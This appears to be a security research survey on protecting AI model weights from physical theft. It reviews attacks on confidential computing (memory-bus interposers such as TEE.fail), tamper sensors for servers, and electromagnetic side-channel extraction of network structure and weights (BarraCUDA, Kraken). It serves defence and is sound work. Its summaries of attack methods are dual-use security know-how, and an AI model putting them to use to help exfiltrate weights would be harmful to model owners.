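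NVIDIA's attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could also present a report from someone else's accelerator as their own. They ran an unprotected chat application for a language model while its users received assurances that NVIDIA's confidential computing was protecting it.

None of these attacks copied a terabyte of weights or touched HBM, which has no slot for such a device. The attackers stole small secrets and used them to make false claims about the machine, which is still a serious threat to weights. A developer that rents servers may release its model only to machines that pass attestation. A thief could then steal a key, which is much smaller than the weights, and use it to have the weights delivered to an unprotected machine. Thiergart and colleagues note that even on Blackwell, the isolation of the accelerator's memory and the checks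 on its code depend on the main processor's TEE.

The amount of memory is part of the problem. Early versions of SGX encrypted a small area, up to 512 megabytes according to Chuang and colleagues or 256 according to Goodin. The small size made it practical to use encryption that gives a different result each time, and to check whether data had been altered or old data replayed. Intel gave up these protections to cover a terabyte on servers. Server memory now uses deterministic encryption, in which the same data encrypted with the same key in the same place always looks the same, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weakness to this choice, and report Intel as saying that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

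The vendors mostly replied that they had not promised to prevent these attacks. Intel does not plan to list Battering RAM or WireTap in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but it says an integrity-checking mode on its newer server processors offers additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change Intel's position on physical attacks. The company told Goodin that a full defence would add significantly to the cost of owning a server.

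AMD plans no mitigations either, as it states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice about a related method reported by a group that included some of the Battering RAM team.

NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk. The physical controls may well do so, but TDX is a weaker safeguard because TEE.fail had just defeated it.

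A $1,000 budget matches RAND's OC1 grade, a lone amateur, but these attacks take more skill than that grade assumes. The thief also needs access to the server and control of its operating system. Large cloud companies make such access difficult, but customers have to trust that they do. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or in "an attacker's basement".

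Some services have responded by checking a processor's location before trusting it, or by accepting only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Both measures make the customer rely on guards, locks and sensors again.

Sensors would have little time to catch such an attack. Goodin says the physical part of TEE.fail takes three minutes and reports that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. Once the thief has the key, he can remove the tap from the memory and use the key elsewhere. An inspection the next day would find no tap, so the owner needs either a sensor that reacts while the case is open or a seal that shows someone opened it.

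### Protecting every place that holds plaintext

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues addresses the gap with rule SR-9, on tamper resistance and detection. It requires accelerators that handle the most sensitive models to have tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext. The rule states that protecting the root of trust is not enough. The root of trust, which holds the chip's identity keys and checks its software, is the small part of the chip that most resembles an HSM. SR-9 gives the compute cores as an example of an attractive target outside it.

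On the eight-H200 server, the rule would cover every accelerator package, including the HBM, and any link that carried weights unencrypted. The draft separately requires encryption for data travelling between accelerators or through the host, so the rule would apply mainly to the packages. Chip makers would also have to apply anti-tamper measures during design and manufacturing, since a flaw planted at the factory could bypass all the later protections.

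SR-9 doesn't say how to do this. The owner chooses the mechanisms according to the threat, and the response to tampering "may include zeroization", the deliberate erasure of secret data. The draft sets no minimum hole size, response time or false-alarm rate, so a manufacturer couldn't use SR-9 alone to decide whether a particular mesh or sensor was good enough. Another rule supplements live sensing with inspections before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

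Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module" that would come close to meeting the rule. It would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant boundary. Unlike an ordinary GPU, which runs whatever program it receives, the module would perform only the operations needed to run a model, and it would have no instruction for copying the weights out. It would keep the weights in a write-once store, separate from the memory for inputs and outputs. Another circuit would check for invalid operations.

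The idea ranked eighth in importance among the priorities chosen by more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Nobody has built such a module, and Gekker and colleagues think a complete one is probably several years from production. They cite estimates from leading firms that the tamper resistance alone would take between 18 months and four years. They argue that FIPS 140-3 would be only a starting point because it was not explicitly designed to stop nation-states.

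Such a module would also have to run nearly as fast as ordinary hardware; the suggested target is a slowdown of less than 10 percent. Owners would have to accept, as HSM users do, that technicians can't open the box to repair it. Discarding a broken module that contains an expensive accelerator could cost far more than discarding a small HSM card.

### Where size helps the owner

In this example, each accelerator holds only an eighth of the model, so a thief who defeats one package gets 125 gigabytes and still needs the other seven pieces. If he took accelerators at random from a large fleet without knowing which piece each one held, he would need about 22 on average to collect all eight. In practice he would do better to attack one server, which holds all eight pieces. Splitting a model protects it against the loss of a single chip, and spreading the pieces across more machines improves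 that protection.

Weights also take longer to copy than a key, which could leave through almost any channel before an alarm had any effect. Copying each chip's 125-gigabyte share of the weights over PCIe takes one or two seconds, while erasing it takes 26 milliseconds. If a sensor detected the copying and started the erasure within a tenth of a second, the thief would get at most 6 to 13 percent of each share. This assumes that a sensor can recognise copying that quickly, which is much harder than detecting a cut wire.

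An owner can extend those seconds to months by limiting how fast data can leave the building. Thiergart and colleagues make such a limit the last line of defence in their draft, because it works even if every detector fails. It relies on the model being much larger than the answers customers need, and they call for other controls where it isn't. A 32-byte key to a stored copy of the weights would fit into a single short answer, so the limit does not protect it and the owner should still keep it in an HSM.

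## Detecting entry into servers and probes on their wiring

A tamper mesh around an eight-accelerator server would need kilometres of line and would have to let out 5,600 watts of heat. Researchers have looked for sensors that cover a larger space with less material. They have filled a computer's case with radio waves, rotated a coarse mesh around the protected equipment, and measured the electrical properties of boards and wires. Only the radio method seems to have a published test on a complete, working server, and that server had no accelerators.

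### Radio waves inside the case

A metal case reflects radio waves, so a signal sent from one antenna inside it reaches a second antenna along many paths, after reflecting off boards, cables and walls. The waves arriving along these paths reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others, in a pattern that depends on everything in the case. A metal needle pushed through the lid disturbs some of the paths and changes the pattern.

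Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, built an alarm on this principle. Their instrument measured the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compared each reading with a reference recording of the intact machine. If the strength at one frequency was *a* in the reference and is *b* now, the difference at that frequency is

1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

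This score is 0 when the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 as one grows much larger than the other. A signal that doubles in strength scores 0.2. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so a faint frequency counts as much as a strong one. The alarm goes off when the average score over all frequencies exceeds a threshold.

The researchers began with an empty aluminium box and a robot that lowered needles through holes in the lid. They could reliably detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick, fine enough to slip between the lines of IBM's mesh, once it was 16 millimetres inside. A 0.3-millimetre needle had little effect until it was more than 10 millimetres inside, because the radio field is weak close to a metal wall.

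They then tested a Dell PowerEdge 2850, a rack server 9 centimetres high with two processors. Its lid had 170 holes that a needle could enter through, and the two antennas covered a region containing 117 of them. Most of the others were in radio shadow, and covering them would have required more antennas.

For ten days the robot pushed a 1-millimetre needle 40 millimetres into the running server, while the processors switched between idling and full load. The load changed the processors' temperature by more than 20 °C, and the radio pattern changed with it. To compensate, the researchers had taken 300 readings under varying load and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes. A pair of commercial radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90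 to 108.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers chose the threshold to fit the data. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of about one every three days.

The system averaged ten readings of a quarter of a second each, so it took about 2.5 seconds to respond to a needle. Lifting the lid changes the pattern much more than a needle does. An alarm within seconds is fast enough to detect a thief fitting a tap to the memory, which took three minutes in the TEE.fail attack, but guards may not arrive in time. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives them five minutes to respond if protected material is accessible outside its containers, and 15 if it is locked away. Until they arrive, only an automatic response, such as erasing the memory, is sure to help.

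The server's antennas were above its mainboard, so a needle from below would probably have gone unnoticed. Staat and colleagues also warned that tools made mostly of material transparent to radio waves might leave a much fainter trace, but they did not test this. Like an HSM, the alarm needs a battery. Gradually updating the reference would compensate for the machine's slow ageing, but might also absorb changes made by a patient thief.

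### Fans and forged signals

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to this system, tested on a desktop computer. The new system adds a circuit board with 64 small reflectors to the case. Each reflector can invert the wave it reflects, so changing the reflectors' settings changes the radio pattern.

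The researchers wanted to use less of the radio spectrum, because regulators restrict transmission across a band as wide as 7 gigahertz. With the whole band, they detected a 0.3-millimetre needle, 20 millimetres deep, at all 250 positions they tried. With a slice of only 20 megahertz they missed many insertions, and a single ventilation fan made the results much worse:

| Reflector settings | Fan | Threshold chosen with | Intact readings that raised an alarm | Needle insertions missed |
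|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Fan off | 0% | 23.8% |
| Random | On | Fan off | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random | On | Fan on | 0% | 77.0% |
| Tuned to cancel the fan's effect | On | Fan off | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Tuned to cancel the fan's effect | On | Fan on | 0% | 22.8% |

The false alarm rates are per reading. At one reading a second, a rate of 2.4 percent would mean a false alarm about every 42 seconds. To avoid this, an owner would have to set the threshold with the fan running and accept that the system misses more than a fifth of the needles.

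The reflectors also help against a thief who transmits a forged signal to cancel the needle's trace. In simulations based on measurements, the thief had an exact copy of the machine and used it to work out this signal. The forgery worked if he knew the reflector settings. If the settings were random and secret, he could at best cancel the average trace, and at the most favourable frequencies he escaped detection less than 10 percent of the time.

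The two uses of the reflectors conflict, because cancelling a fan requires particular settings while resisting forgery requires unpredictable ones. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues suggest finding many settings that cancel the fan and switching among them at random, but they have not tried this yet.

### A transmitter in a room that bans wireless devices

The SL5 draft appears to prohibit this kind of alarm. It requires any system with network access to protected weights to be in a "Red Zone", a hardened area shielded to keep radio signals from escaping. All equipment there must be hardwired, with "no wireless devices permitted". The draft makes no exception for a radio used as a sensor.

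An anti-tamper radio is a transmitter inside the machine that holds the weights, and malicious software might take control of it and use it to send out data. The cheap radio chips that Staat and colleagues used can send 6.8 megabits per second. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take about two weeks, but sending a 256-bit key would take less than 40 microseconds.

However, the draft also requires shielded rack enclosures for the systems that process the most sensitive models, and these would also block the alarm's signal. An exception might be safe if the radio could send only a fixed waveform and were connected to the server only by the wire that carried the alarm. To send anything else, the thief would need to alter the radio's hardware, which is inside the monitored space.

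### A spinning mesh

*Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) proposes spinning a coarse, cheap mesh around the protected computer to make the mesh harder to attack. The computer stays still, and its power and data cables enter through a hollow shaft. The mesh detects cutting and drilling in the usual way, while an accelerometer on the spinning part detects any attempt to slow it.

The accelerometer measures centrifugal acceleration, which is ω²*r*, where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 centimetres from the axis, this is more than 100 times the acceleration of gravity. Halving the speed reduces the acceleration to a quarter, which any commercial accelerometer can detect. A thief could not spin along with the mesh, because people can tolerate only about 20 times gravity, and only briefly,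 so he would need a robot that rotated with it.

Vibration is unlikely to cause false alarms at these accelerations. Götte and Scheuermann note that ground acceleration in the 2011 Tohoku earthquake reached about 0.3 times gravity, and that a car's structure experiences more than 10 times gravity in a crash at 30 kilometres per hour.

The design also allows much better cooling than a sealed module. The mesh can have long gaps that let air through, because it only has to sweep over each part of the computer once per turn. The researchers calculated that a layer of heat-conducting resin 5 millimetres thick and 5 centimetres square would pass about 30 watts at a temperature difference of 60 °C. At the same difference, an ordinary processor cooler could in theory remove 600 watts, nearly the 700 watts that one H200 produces.

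The shaft is the weakest point, because the mesh moves slowly near the axis and the shaft has to pass through it. The researchers accepted this flaw in their prototype. An AI server would need a wide shaft for its power and network cables, and perhaps coolant hoses.

The mesh's size is another problem. A server case 45 centimetres wide and 35 high measures 57 centimetres from corner to corner, so a mesh spinning around it would not fit in a standard 19-inch rack, which is about 48 centimetres wide. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, the mesh's rim would move at over 100 kilometres per hour. The method looks better suited to a single accelerator board than to a whole server.

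### The impedance of boards and power networks

Other sensors monitor the circuits themselves. Impedance, a circuit's opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency. The network that delivers power to a chip includes voltage regulators, capacitors, layers of copper and the chip's package. Adding or removing a part, or thinning the package, changes the network's impedance at some frequencies.

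Tahoura Mosavirik and others in Shahin Tajik's group at Worcester Polytechnic Institute developed this method. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues report that the group used it to detect added resistors and package polishing on an FPGA, a chip whose logic circuits the user can reconfigure. The polishing result is particularly relevant to accelerators because HBM has no exposed wiring, so a thief who wants to probe it has to start by damaging the package. A sensor on the case can't distinguish that damage from any other work inside the server.

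Impedance measurement needs a trusted reference for each board, because no two boards are quite the same. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of malicious circuits hidden in sensors, makes this point when it suggests the method as a defence, and adds that smaller modifications change the impedance less. If someone tampers with a board before the owner takes the reference, the reference will include the effects of the tampering.

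Measurements would also be noisy near an accelerator. An accelerator drawing 700 watts at roughly one volt carries a current of about 700 amperes, which rises and falls with the workload. It is an open question how small a change could be detected on a board with a busy accelerator.

### Echoes on a memory bus

The 2025 attackers placed a device between a processor and its memory. Xu, Mauldin and colleagues had already designed a circuit that might detect such a device (*A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base*, 2020).

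An electrical signal travelling along a board's wiring partly reflects wherever the impedance changes. No wire is perfectly uniform, so each one produces its own faint pattern of reflections. A probe alters the pattern, and the delay of the altered reflection shows how far along the wire the probe is.

Laboratory instruments that measure such echoes are too bulky to build into a chip, so the design uses a comparator, a simple circuit that outputs 1 if the echo's voltage is above a reference and 0 if it is below. Random noise affects each result, so the proportion of 1s over many repetitions gives how far the echo's voltage is from the reference. The circuit then shifts the moment of measurement by 11 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and repeats, which locates a change in the wiring to within about 0.8 millimetres. The edges of ordinary data signals serve as test pulses, so measuring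 doesn't interrupt the bus.

In the laboratory, a wire soldered to the line caused a large change that persisted after the researchers removed the wire. A magnetic probe held near the line without touching it caused a small but clear change. The researchers also detected when they had replaced the chip at the far end with another of the same model.

The published error rates come from a different test, in which the circuit had to distinguish one 25-centimetre line from five others. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold at which the circuit was equally likely to reject the right line and accept a wrong one. The error rate was then below 0.06 percent at room temperature, 0.14 percent when the temperature varied between 23 and 75 °C, and 0.27 percent under vibration.

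These rates would still be too high for an alarm. A check takes up to 50 microseconds, so the circuit could make 20,000 a second. At that rate, an error rate of 0.06 percent would cause 12 false rejections a second. Requiring several failures in a row would help if the errors were independent, but errors caused by vibration may come in bursts. The researchers expected monitoring several wires together to greatly reduce the error rate, but had not tested this.

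Their prototype also ran at only 156 megahertz. A follow-up by Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, *Runtime Detection of Probing/Tampering on Interconnecting Buses*, applied a simpler circuit to a working DDR4 memory bus that made 2.4 billion transfers per second. The circuit samples the signal leaving the chip exactly where it changes from 0 to 1, so about half the samples are 1s. A probe slightly shifts the signal's timing, which changes that proportion.

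While the memory was in use, the circuit detected two different interposers, a probe touching the bus at either of two points, and a sudden drop in temperature. Detecting the drop is useful against a thief who chills the memory to preserve its contents. However, the researchers monitored only the clock line. An interposer connects to every line, but a probe on one data line might not affect the clock. The researchers also reported no false-alarm rate.

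A bus fingerprint stored at installation can reveal an interposer even if a thief fitted it while the server was off and the lid alarm had failed, because the fingerprint will not match when the server restarts. But an owner can't add this protection to existing servers, because the fingerprinting circuit has to be in the chip that drives the bus. Xu and colleagues believe their method would also work on PCIe, but they tested it only on memory.

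### Conditions inside an AI server

An eight-accelerator server would disturb all these measurements more than the researchers' test machines did. It needs many powerful fans, and a single desktop fan overwhelmed the radio system until the researchers tuned the reflectors. Its power draw also varies by kilowatts as requests arrive, so the reference recordings would have to cover a wide range of temperatures.

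Staat and colleagues dealt with fluctuation by ignoring the least stable frequencies. But the 2025 experiments showed that a needle affects different narrow groups of frequencies depending on its position, so the more frequencies an owner discards, the more likely it is that a needle in some position will go undetected.

Liquid cooling could remove most of the fans. But it requires openings for hoses, and water absorbs radio waves at these frequencies, so the hoses would create their own shadows. None of the radio experiments included liquid cooling.

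Cables cause a similar difficulty. Moving a cable inside the case changes the radio pattern, which helps detect a thief who has moved one. But a cable that passes through the wall of the case can also carry radio signals in and out, so a technician who touches it outside might set off the alarm. In an AI server, these cables include thick power cables and often a separate network connection for each accelerator.

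### How often technicians would open the case

In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s and attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If each server held eight accelerators, that is about 1.1 hardware interruptions per server per year.

Many faults clear after a restart, but if one in four required a technician to open the case, a fleet of 1,000 servers would have about 270 legitimate openings a year, or five a week. Upgrades and planned maintenance would add to that. Servers that only run models may fail at a different rate.

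An HSM destroys itself when opened, which would be far too expensive here. After a radio alarm, the owner can instead close the case and record a new reference. But a dishonest technician could fit a tap during a real repair, and the new reference would then include the tap. The owner therefore needs to know that the machine is free of taps when the new reference is recorded.

Götte and Scheuermann suggest a procedure for their spinning module that would also suit a server. The owner gives a trusted technician a cryptographic token that permits one machine to shut down during a set period. If anyone opens the machine without a token, it destroys its identity key, so the owner can check after the repair that the same machine has returned to service. For sensitive work, the owner can require independent witnesses. The SL5 draft already requires at least two authorised people in a Red Zone at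 all times.

The token shows that the opening was authorised but not what the technician did. Bus fingerprints could help show that. If the technician replaces a fan, the fingerprints of the memory and PCIe lines should stay the same, and a change would justify an inspection. If the technician replaces a memory module, the fingerprints of its lines will change anyway, so the owner has to rely on the witnesses.

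### Where to put the boundary

An owner can reduce the number of openings by enclosing less equipment. The table compares three possible boundaries, using Meta's failure rate and 700 watts per accelerator:

| Boundary | Accelerator heat | Hardware interruptions per year | What passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 0.7 kW | About 0.1 | Power, cooling, PCIe and NVLink |
| A server with eight | 5.6 kW | About 1.1 | Power, cooling and network cables |
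| A rack with 72 | 50 kW | About 10 | Thicker power and cooling lines, more network cables |

Enclosing each accelerator separately keeps fans, disks and power supplies outside, so technicians can repair them without opening an enclosure that holds secrets. The links between accelerators are also outside, so they need encryption. Accelerators and their memory caused more than half of the interruptions Meta recorded, so a fleet of 1,000 servers would still have about two faults a day in the sealed parts. The owner would have to reset or replace those parts without opening them.

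The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues describe would fit the smallest enclosure best, though a large model would need several modules connected by encrypted links. The module would have no instruction for copying the weights out, so it would also stop malicious software from stealing them, a kind of theft that entry sensors can't detect. The experts who set the priorities ranked confidential computing fourth, above the module. The two would work together, with encryption protecting the weights outside the module and the enclosure protecting them inside it.

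Removing heat is the hardest part of the design. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a layer of resin could conduct only about a twentieth of the heat from one H200. A metal cooling plate could form one wall of the enclosure, but the sensors would then have to detect drilling through the plate. A fine mesh could cover the other sides, which would be much smaller than those of a server.

Proposals for monitoring compliance with AI rules include similar enclosures. In a 2025 report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, James Petrie and Onni Aarne propose combining a secure enclosure around the accelerator with a "guarantee processor", which monitors how the accelerator is used and checks this against agreed rules. Their options range from new firmware for existing hardware to custom chips. The enclosure is mainly meant to stop the operator from interfering with the guarantee processor, but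 it would also obstruct a thief trying to reach the weights.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses less demanding measures, such as tamper-evident seals and on-site inspections supplemented by video surveillance, which many data centres already have. It cautions that inspections can only be so thorough. For stronger protection, it recommends exploring enclosures that derive a key from their own physical structure, like the capacitive cover described earlier.

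A verifier needs the stronger kind because the operator may have months alone with the hardware. An owner guarding its own building can get more from seals and cameras, since a thief has to break the seal, avoid the cameras and leave before anyone checks. Seals and cameras also work on servers the owner already has, while bus monitoring and secure weight modules require new hardware from chip makers.

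## Listening to emissions, and whether a listener can be noticed

Seals, cameras and sensors inside a server respond to someone getting in, but some of a chip's emissions pass through the case, so a thief can record them without opening it. Researchers have used emissions to recover thousands of weights from small GPUs and faint traces of weights from a large one. These results make it possible to estimate how much work recovering a complete model would take, though RAND reported that many people doubt it could be done.

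### Why a weight affects a chip's emissions

A chip stores each number as a row of bits. Flipping a bit between 0 and 1 moves a little electric charge, so the current at any instant depends on how many bits are flipping. The changing current produces a changing magnetic field around the wires.

To use a weight, the chip multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a running total. Suppose the total is 12 and the input is 3. A weight of 5 makes the new total 27, which changes four bits of the stored number. A weight of 4 makes it 24, which changes two. Someone who knows the input and the old total can work out how many bits each possible weight would change. A weight of 1 would also change two bits, but if the input were 2, it would change one bit and a weight of 4 would still change two. After enough different inputs, only the correct weight gives predictions that consistently fit the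 measurements well.

A single measurement is almost useless because many other circuits switch at the same moment. Their contribution varies randomly from one measurement to the next, so averaging *N* measurements divides this noise by the square root of *N*. If the noise is 100 times as large as the difference in signal between two candidate weights, averaging 10,000 measurements reduces it to the size of that difference, and averaging 250,000 reduces it to a fifth of the difference. If the signal is half as strong, the listener needs four times as many measurements. Researchers have used this kind of statistical analysis since the 1990s to extract keys from smartcards.

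### The structure of a network

A network's structure (the number, types and sizes of its layers) leaks far more readily than its weights, because each layer keeps much of the chip busy for thousands of clock cycles or more, and different types of layer draw different amounts of power.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor a few millimetres from a GPU's power cable. They recorded its signal while each of 64 test networks processed one batch of inputs, then gave the recordings to a classifier trained on recordings from the same kind of GPU. The classifier identified every step in the right order for 40 of the networks. Across all 64, its output needed an average of about 12 corrections per 100 steps.

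The signal depended on the kind of operation but not on the values of the numbers. The sensor took 47,000 readings a second, so a chip running at one gigahertz goes through about 21,000 clock cycles between readings. A recording this coarse can show a layer but not an individual multiplication.

Ashley Kurian and colleagues obtained more detail from a Google Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices such as cameras, by placing a probe on top of the chip. They compared the emissions of each layer with about 5,000 recorded candidates and used each match to choose the candidates for the next layer. NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, a press release, reports that this recreated a model "with 99.91% accuracy". That figure doesn't establish that they recovered the weights, because the paper's abstract describes extracting only layer settings, such as the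 number of nodes and the size of filters, and doesn't mention weights.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues worked from much farther away in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Their receiver fits in a backpack and was normally one metre from the computer. They tested five consumer GPUs and 260 networks new to their software, with recordings that lasted 0.12 seconds on average. The software labelled the layers correctly for 97.6 percent of the recorded time and got 94.0 percent of the layer settings right.

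On one of these GPUs, accuracy for layers was still 86.7 percent at five metres but fell to 42.3 percent at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. In a preliminary test, a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres.

These were desktop computers with one GPU running one network. A large model runs on several accelerators at once, and their signals overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the signals with several antennas but have not tried it. Their software was also less accurate on a GPU of a different generation from the one it was trained on, with an average layer accuracy of 70.5 percent.

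A thief who knows only the structure still has to train the model, which is the expense he wanted to avoid. He can use the structure to build an imitation, search for inputs that cause errors in it, and try them on the original. In the NDSS experiments, this raised the success rate of such attacks by about 20 percentage points compared with using a mixture of standard networks. He may also need the structure before he can extract the weights.

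### The weights themselves

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two small GPUs that NVIDIA sells for robots and cameras. They removed the heatsinks, cooled the chips with a fan, and held a probe close to the chip or the components beside it. They assumed the thief already knew the network's structure and the inputs.

The researchers extracted 9,564 parameters in the first two layers of an image-recognition network from the Jetson Nano, using up to 20 million measurements recorded over 10 days. They extracted 316 parameters from the newer Jetson Orin Nano, using up to 3 million measurements recorded over a day. The network has millions of parameters, so even the larger number is less than 1 percent of the total.

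The researchers stopped at the first layer on the Orin Nano because in later layers the chip combines four eight-bit weights in one step. A listener then has to guess all four together, from about 4.3 billion possibilities instead of 256. A full extraction needed more computing power than the researchers had, though they thought a well-funded company or state could manage it. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

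*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in large models. These circuits do more work in parallel, which adds noise, but they also multiply the same weight by many inputs at once. *Kraken* improved its predictions by adding up the effects of all these multiplications. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, with about 100,000 to 300,000 measurements per weight. Those weights are about 3 percent of the network if each filter in the second layer covers all 32 outputs of the first.

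*Kraken* also reports a test on an RTX 4090, a large consumer GPU, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The antenna was one metre away, with a sheet of glass in between. By the usual formula, the far field of a chip this size begins about one centimetre away, so a "far-field" measurement can still be taken close to the chip. The researchers targeted three weights, and in each case assumed that the thief already knew seven neighbouring weights. That left 5,106 possible values. After 2 million measurements, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

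This is evidence that weights affect what a large GPU radiates, but it falls far short of stealing them. *Kraken* describes its work as a proof of concept and says that exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

| Experiment | Chip | Distance | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Desktop GPUs | Millimetres from the power cable | One batch of inputs | Structure: 40 of 64 networks exact |
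| Kurian and colleagues, reported by NC State | Google Edge TPU | On the chip | Not given | Layer settings: 99.91% accuracy |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Usually 1 m, useful to about 6 m | One recording of about 0.12 s | Structure: 97.6% for layers, 94.0% for settings |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Close to the chip | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters, under 1% of the model |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | Close to the chip | Up to 3 million | 316 parameters |
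| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | Close to the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 | 288 weights, perhaps 3% of a tiny network |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | 1 m, through glass | 2 million | One weight identified and two narrowed down, out of about a billion |

### From hundreds of weights to a trillion

In *BarraCUDA*, recovering each eight-bit weight took about five minutes of computing once the recordings were ready. *Kraken* needed roughly a thirtieth as many measurements. If computing time falls in proportion, each weight would take about 10 seconds.

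The next table applies both rates to three targets. It assumes that the time per weight stays the same in a larger model, and that the thief has good recordings from every part of every chip and can choose the inputs as freely as the researchers did.

| Target | One computer, 5 minutes per value | 10,000 computers, 5 minutes | 10,000 computers, 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key, treated as 32 one-byte values | 2 hours 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
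| 4.2 million weights | 40 years | 35 hours | 70 minutes |
| One trillion weights | 9.5 million years | 950 years | 32 years |

Recording the emissions would take much less time than computing the weights from them. Every pass through an ordinary network uses all its weights, so *BarraCUDA* predicts that attacking more layers would not require more measurements. An eight-H200 server that makes 38 passes a second would make 300,000 in a little over two hours. But a probe held close to a large chip picks up emissions from only part of it, so the thief might need many probes on each of the eight accelerators.

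The near-field attack in *Kraken* is harder to use on language models. It worked because the researchers set some inputs to zero, so that only one weight affected each result. Users of a language model supply text, which the model converts into fixed lists of numbers before the first multiplication, so they can't set those numbers freely. Without that control, a thief would have to search up to 2⁴⁴ possibilities (about 18 trillion) for a single weight, according to *Kraken*. Even this requires holding part of the calculation constant, which the researchers concede may not be very practical. They left the alternative, attacking the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, for later work.

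The times in the table are therefore far too short for a language model with current methods, and the doubts RAND reported still look justified for a complete frontier model.

*Kraken* replies that a thief may not need to steal all the weights. Many companies start from a public model, which the thief could download, and adapt it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A typical LoRA might add 65,536 weights to a matrix that has 16.8 million, or 0.4 percent. If a company adapts two such matrices in each of 32 layers, it adds 4.2 million weights, the number in the middle row of the table.

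The reply is sound for companies that adapt public models. It doesn't help a thief if the original weights are secret, and *Kraken* says he would then have to recover all of them. He would do better to listen for the key that decrypts the stored copy. In the table, a key is assumed to leak as readily as a weight, but designers of cryptographic chips have had decades to reduce leaks from keys.

One of their methods, masking, splits each secret value into random shares and calculates with them. Another, balancing, adds dummy circuits that even out the power draw. *Machine-Learning-based Side-Channel Attack Detection for FPGA SoCs*, by Bauer, Nassar and colleagues, cites designs in which masking increased the size of the circuit by up to 200 percent and balancing increased it by 646 percent. A manufacturer can accept that for a small encryption circuit, but hardly for an entire accelerator.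 Shuffling the order of the multiplications needs less hardware but slows the model down.

### Sensing a probe beside the chip

A probe that is close enough to pick up a chip's magnetic field also disturbs it. Bauer and colleagues describe a sensor based on this effect, which Homma and colleagues published in 2014. The chip contains small coils, each in a circuit that oscillates at a frequency of

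*f* = 1 / (2π√(*LC*))

where *L* is the circuit's inductance and *C* its capacitance. When a probe approaches, it couples to the coil and changes *L*. If *L* falls by 2 percent, the frequency rises by about 1 percent, and the chip can detect the change by counting oscillations.

This sensor responds to the probe itself, so the chip could stop work or erase a key before the thief had enough measurements. However, the chip's designer has to build the sensor in, and ordinary commercial chips don't have one. A small coil senses only objects very close to it, so a large accelerator would need many coils. Each accelerator also has a metal cooling plate pressed against it, and the sensor would have to treat the plate's effect as normal.

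Bauer and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology wanted a method for hardware that people already own. They looked for the changes a thief makes before taking a measurement, rather than for the measurement itself. The thief may remove the fan and heatsink to get a probe close to the chip, or insert a small resistor into the power supply to measure the current.

The test used unmodified development boards with an FPGA and only the chip's built-in temperature and voltage sensors. The chip runs a known load for 30 seconds and records how its temperature and voltage respond. A temperature limit alone would not work, because a busy, intact board in a room at 46 °C can be as hot as an idle board without a heatsink in a room at 30 °C. Under the known load, a board without a heatsink heats up faster, and one with an added resistor shows a larger voltage drop. A small program trained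 on examples of both conditions then detects tampering from these readings. The manufacturer's own tamper monitor, which uses fixed limits, missed both changes.

The program was right in 166 of 168 tests for a missing heatsink (98.8 percent) and 20 of 22 tests for an added resistor (90.9 percent). The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from so few tests. An external fan, which a thief might use to replace the missing cooling, did not affect the accuracy.

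The researchers also tried the program, without retraining it, on an intact board of another type. It was right 95.2 percent of the time about the heatsink and 83 percent about the resistor. Because the board was intact, every mistake was a false alarm. At the heatsink error rate of 4.8 percent, an owner who tested 8,000 accelerators once a day would get 384 false alarms a day. The program would have to be trained on each accelerator model, and perhaps on each machine.

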